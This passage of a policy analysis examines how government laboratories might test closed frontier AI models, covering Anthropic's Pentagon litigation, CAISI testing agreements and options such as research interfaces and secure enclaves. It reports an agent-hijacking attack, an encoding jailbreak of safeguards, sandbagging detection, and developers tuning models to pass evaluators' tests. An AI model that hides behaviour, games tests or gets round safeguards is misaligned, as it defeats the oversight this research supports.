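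By the summer the government had changed its argument and was mainly worried that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future version. The Pentagon reduces that risk by testing each new version and deciding whether to install it. But hidden behaviour can be very hard to find, as the sandbagging exercise showed, so the worry was not absurd. The government had no evidence, though, that Anthropic intended to train in such behaviour.

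On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law behind the designation, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. DOE was among the agencies whose orders to stop using Claude she found unlawful.

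The Pentagon had issued a second designation under a different statute, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported the majority's holding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorised. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

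The rulings can stand together because the courts were applying different statutes, but the courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin had examined a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She saw an ordinary technical problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve. The appeals court saw refusals of government requests as evidence of a security risk. Lin's reading seems fairer to Anthropic's conduct, but the majority was right that an innocent refusal leaves a user who needs an answer in an emergency just as badly off.

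On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence because they don't show how often the court declined to step in.

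The ruling does not remove Claude from the national laboratories, because the designation covers only the Pentagon's purchases. But the 2018 law gives other agency heads the same power. While the ruling stands, an energy secretary who disliked a developer's conditions could try to exclude the company from DOE's systems too.

Salem reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's Pentagon agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Limits that restate government policy are easier to obtain, but they protect the developer less because the government can change its policy.

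A laboratory that held the weights would still face the refusals that the developer had trained into the model. These would be a particular problem at the NNSA laboratories, because Anthropic trains Claude not to help make nuclear weapons. Laboratory staff would need either a version without that restriction or permission to retrain the model, and a developer would have good reason to limit both.

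A developer would probably find it much easier to agree on limits for researchers who only study its model. An agreement could restrict the copy to that research and forbid operational use, and the government would give up little by accepting. For scientists who use the model in weapons work, the developer would do better to approve whole projects in advance, as OpenAI seems to do at the NNSA laboratories, than to consider exceptions as they arise. During the negotiations, Anthropic reportedly offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time, and Michael treated the offer as a demand for a role in military decisions.

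## Could researchers study closed models without the laboratories holding a copy?

Government researchers already test unreleased closed models, and most of these tests don't require a national laboratory to hold the weights. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with five developers, and the executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to covered frontier models. The published terms don't mention weights. Researchers who need access to a model's internals could work on the developer's premises, use an interface that the developer runs, or rely on encrypted computing. Outsiders have rarely done any of these with the best closed models.

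### Testing through Commerce

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

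The most detailed accounts of this access come from the companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to versions of Claude ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, early versions of the company's safeguards, internal documents about their weaknesses, and the live scores that its safety classifiers gave to each prompt. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar help for the UK institute, including access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. Neither account lists access to weights, activations or gradients. Both date from September 2025, so the access may have deepened since.

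Even without access to the models' internals, the testers found serious problems. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have controlled the systems it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. At Anthropic, government testers got harmful requests past the safeguards by encoding them, and the method worked so generally that the company restructured the safeguards. These tests concerned safeguards and products, which can properly be tested by examining a model's outputs, so they are little evidence of whether CAISI could find a hidden objective or a model that was sandbagging.

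"Access" can also mean different arrangements. A survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked AI companies for the deepest access they had given outside evaluators before a release. Its top option, "direct read/write access to internal activations or weights", covers both an evaluator who reads activations on the company's servers and one who receives a copy of the weights.

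Classified testing probably requires another copy of the weights, as NNSA's tests of Claude on nuclear topics did, but a cloud company, rather than a laboratory, could hold it.

DOE takes part in CAISI's work through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed DOE and ten of its laboratories among the initial members. Members regularly comment on evaluations and may join them. Laboratory scientists can therefore contribute nuclear or biological expertise to a test even if their laboratory has no agreement with the developer. NIST has not published which laboratories have joined particular evaluations or what they could see.

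### The June order and the August framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invited developers in June to submit covered frontier models for review, and it concentrates on hacking. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmark. The "trusted partners" who receive a model after the government's review of up to 30 days could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

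Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, just over the European Union's benchmark of 20 and far more than evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order does not define "access" or mention weights.

It also doesn't name DOE in the section on testing models, although other agencies may help "as appropriate". DOE has a clearer role in a presidential memorandum issued three days later. According to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum tells the energy secretary and several national security officials to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing and research, but its purpose is to keep the technology safe from attack, and the memorandum gives DOE no right to examine a company's model.

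The White House finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 and declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the terms, based on unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings about the framework. It covers only closed models, which would be "stored in high-security environments" during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part.

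The word "stored" is the strongest public hint that developers might hand over weights, because a government that only sent questions to a company's servers would have nothing to store. But the word could also refer to storage on secure servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not released the framework, so outsiders can't tell which meaning is intended.

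If the government holds copies, the short review limits the risk but doesn't make it negligible. In the earlier illustration, a custodian with a 1% annual chance of theft would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk over 30 days. But those days would come before release, when a stolen model is worth most. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers get, but the developer would have little time to fix any serious problems.

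Critics doubt that participation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points to events soon after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. A company that had watched this would find it hard to refuse a request for deeper access. That makes the lack of published terms more worrying, though there is no public evidence that officials have used this pressure to obtain weights.

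### Working on the developer's premises

A developer could let outside researchers study its model on its own computers in a guarded room. The researchers would pass a background check, use temporary accounts, and leave with only the notes and results the developer had inspected. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and personnel screening to let outsiders examine sensitive material.

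AI companies have already given outsiders similar access in court cases. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed to inspect its training data in a secured room at its office, on a computer without internet access. The inspection covered data, not the model's internals, but it shows that a company can open closely guarded material even to people who are suing it.

Researchers working on site at the developer could run every experiment that white-box access allows, including the retraining that exposed a sandbagging model in the UK exercise. Someone who noticed an odd pattern in one layer could look at the next layer within minutes and ask the engineers who trained the model about it. A laboratory with only a copy of the weights might have nobody who could answer. The developer could also let visitors search the training data, which helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing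 game.

The researchers would have to trust the developer's machines and software. If the company's tool for reading activations skipped some layers, a visitor might not notice. They would also have to trust the company to release their results, since its staff would inspect whatever left the room. Researchers could also lose work stored on the company's computers. In November 2024, *The New York Times* and other publishers told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their experts' work on computers the company provided. The publishers did not allege that this was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account.

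For classified work, the government would also have to approve the room and its computers. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance allows its cleared staff to work with secrets, but the company would need this approval before nuclear specialists could compare Claude's answers with real weapons data. Building one room for visiting scientists might still be easier than securing another copy of the weights, particularly for research that involves no classified information.

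### Research interfaces

A developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and let researchers do more than prompt it. A researcher could send 3,000 transcripts and ask for the activations of one layer, or send a file of training examples. The developer's software would run the transcripts and return the activations, or retrain the model on the examples and give the researcher access to the result. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access.

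The engineering needed to study a model remotely already exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, runs large open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers send code that reads or changes activations as the model runs. OpenAI has let customers retrain some of its models on their own examples for years, although it screens the examples. For a closed model, the main obstacle is deciding which results researchers can safely receive.

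Much of the useful information fits in small files. Suppose again that one layer's activations for a single token fill 20 kilobytes. A researcher training a probe to detect lies might need one averaged activation from each of 3,000 transcripts, or 60 megabytes. Keeping the activations for every token would take about 60 gigabytes if each transcript had 1,000 tokens. The researcher could avoid both transfers by sending the code that trains the probe and receiving only the finished probe, a file of about 20 kilobytes. A file that small reveals very little about a model with trillions of weights.

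Steering would also work through an interface, because the researcher sends a pattern and gets back text. The most useful test for sandbagging, retraining on a single worked example, would work too, because a developer could easily accept a job that small. Testing what a thief could do with the model would be harder to arrange, because the researcher would be uploading harmful examples that the developer's filters are meant to reject.

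The interface would need limits to stop researchers from reconstructing parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that people can work out details such as a model's size from output probabilities alone. A developer would therefore have to cap requests or return finished analyses instead of raw activations, and researchers with new ideas would keep running into those limits.

Researchers using an interface must trust the developer even more than visitors to its premises do, since they can't see the machine. They have to believe that the server ran the model they asked for and returned its real activations. The developer also sees their questions and could work out what they are looking for. OpenAI has offered some outside testers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data, but the testers have to rely on that promise. For classified questions, the interface would have to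 run on a classified cloud.

### Encrypted computing

Encrypted computing could let a laboratory test a model with secret questions while the developer kept the weights secret from the laboratory. The most practical version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The researchers write a test program, and both sides inspect it.
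2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The developer then sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the researchers send the key to their encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

In 2024 the non-profit group OpenMined tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK institute, using harmless stand-ins for the secret model and questions. This first test didn't show that the method would work for a frontier model spread over many chips. Charnock and colleagues warn that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

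Other methods use mathematics instead of protected hardware, so nobody has to trust the chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, for instance, a developer can show that a particular score came from a particular model without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes vastly more computing than running the test, so it is not yet practical for the largest models.

An enclave can in principle run any experiment that fits in an agreed program, including probes, gradients and retraining. It is poorly suited to exploration, because researchers can't look at raw activations and decide what to try next. Both sides must inspect a new program for each new idea, and the developer would have to do so carefully, since its results could contain hidden pieces of the weights.

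Researchers would have to trust the chip's maker. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs don't try to stop tampering, so each side would also have to trust anyone who could physically reach the machine. Tampering could expose the laboratory's questions if the machine stood at the developer's site, or the weights if it stood at the laboratory. In the second case, the laboratory would hold an encrypted copy without the key, so it would not quite be a custodian, but a spy there who could defeat the hardware would get the model.

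| | Experiments | Whom the researcher must trust | Classified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site study | All of them, with room to improvise | The developer's machines and its review of results | Only in a room and on computers the government has approved |
| Research interface | Probes, steering and small retraining jobs, within limits | The developer's servers and its promises about data | Only if the interface runs on a classified system |
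| Secure enclave | Any that both sides have agreed in advance | The chip maker and whoever can touch the machine | Only if the government accepts the hardware |

A laboratory that needed access to a model's internals for unclassified research could probably start with an interface and send a few people to the developer for any experiments the interface didn't allow. Encrypted computing is the least developed option, but the only one designed to protect both the laboratory's and the developer's secrets.

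### Can a developer shape what researchers find?

Research that depends on a developer's permission may produce the findings the developer prefers. The company can choose which version outsiders see, how long they have access and which results they may publish. It can also learn what the testers look for and train the next model to do well on those tests. Even an honest company may skew the findings by giving more generous terms to evaluators it gets along with.

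In September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find problems later, but it would miss the period when Anthropic could most easily change the safeguards. Conner asks whether the White House framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, so the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Either way, the institute lost early access because it had no right to it, despite having one of the strongest records in this research.

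Some restrictions are justified because a developer needs some say over how outsiders run a model that can attack real systems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing, including those on requests to lower safeguards or connect a model to the internet, after the UK institute reported a problem during a routine hacking evaluation.

Testers under the present system have found unwelcome problems, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the encoding attack on Claude, and both companies published them. This is some evidence in the system's favor, but the companies could fix these problems and then describe the work as a success. A finding that a model deceives its users, with no known remedy, would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to let outsiders publish.

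Moving a copy to a laboratory would remove some of the developer's influence. The company could no longer watch the research or cut it off, and scientists could repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. But the company would still choose which version to deliver. The laboratory could check that choice only by comparing a fingerprint of its copy with one for the model that serves customers, and the developer could publish that fingerprint whether or not a laboratory held the weights. Similarly, developers could make experiments repeatable by keeping older models available to evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. This would also make it harder for a company to report only its best results.

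Congress could address the permission problem by requiring developers to provide access on fixed terms, such as 30 days with named tools and a deadline for reviewing papers. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Anthropic supports compulsory testing and independent assessment. Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify companies' voluntary audits. That would help if the body could choose its own tests, but an auditor that depends on the industry for its budget has a reason to be lenient.

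Companies could also embed outside evaluators for months or years. The evaluators could watch a model develop, see the tests that went badly, and examine systems that the company uses internally but never releases. An evaluator who arrives a month before launch sees much less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s and limits how long each one stays, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI companies would worry more than power companies about inspectors carrying know-how to a rival. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass on what they had learned.

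*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, proposes that federally funded research and development centers independently assess the evaluation standards in the June order. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The Defense Department would designate centers to check the work, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assess. They already have secure facilities and technical staff.

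The centers would be less independent of the government. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but a contractor that depends on Defense Department income may hesitate to tell the NSA, part of that department, that its test is wrong. The proposal would do more to stop developers from influencing the assessors than to correct an agency that refuses to change its test. It also concerns decisions about hacking ability and includes no request for weights.

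None of the four centers is a DOE laboratory, although 16 of DOE's 17 laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers. The DOE laboratories could offer the same independence from developers' money, and they might find it easier to disagree with the NSA because they answer to a different department. But several now have partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic and use the companies' models every day. A laboratory that wanted to act as an assessor would need to separate the scientists who judge a model from the managers who negotiate for its use.
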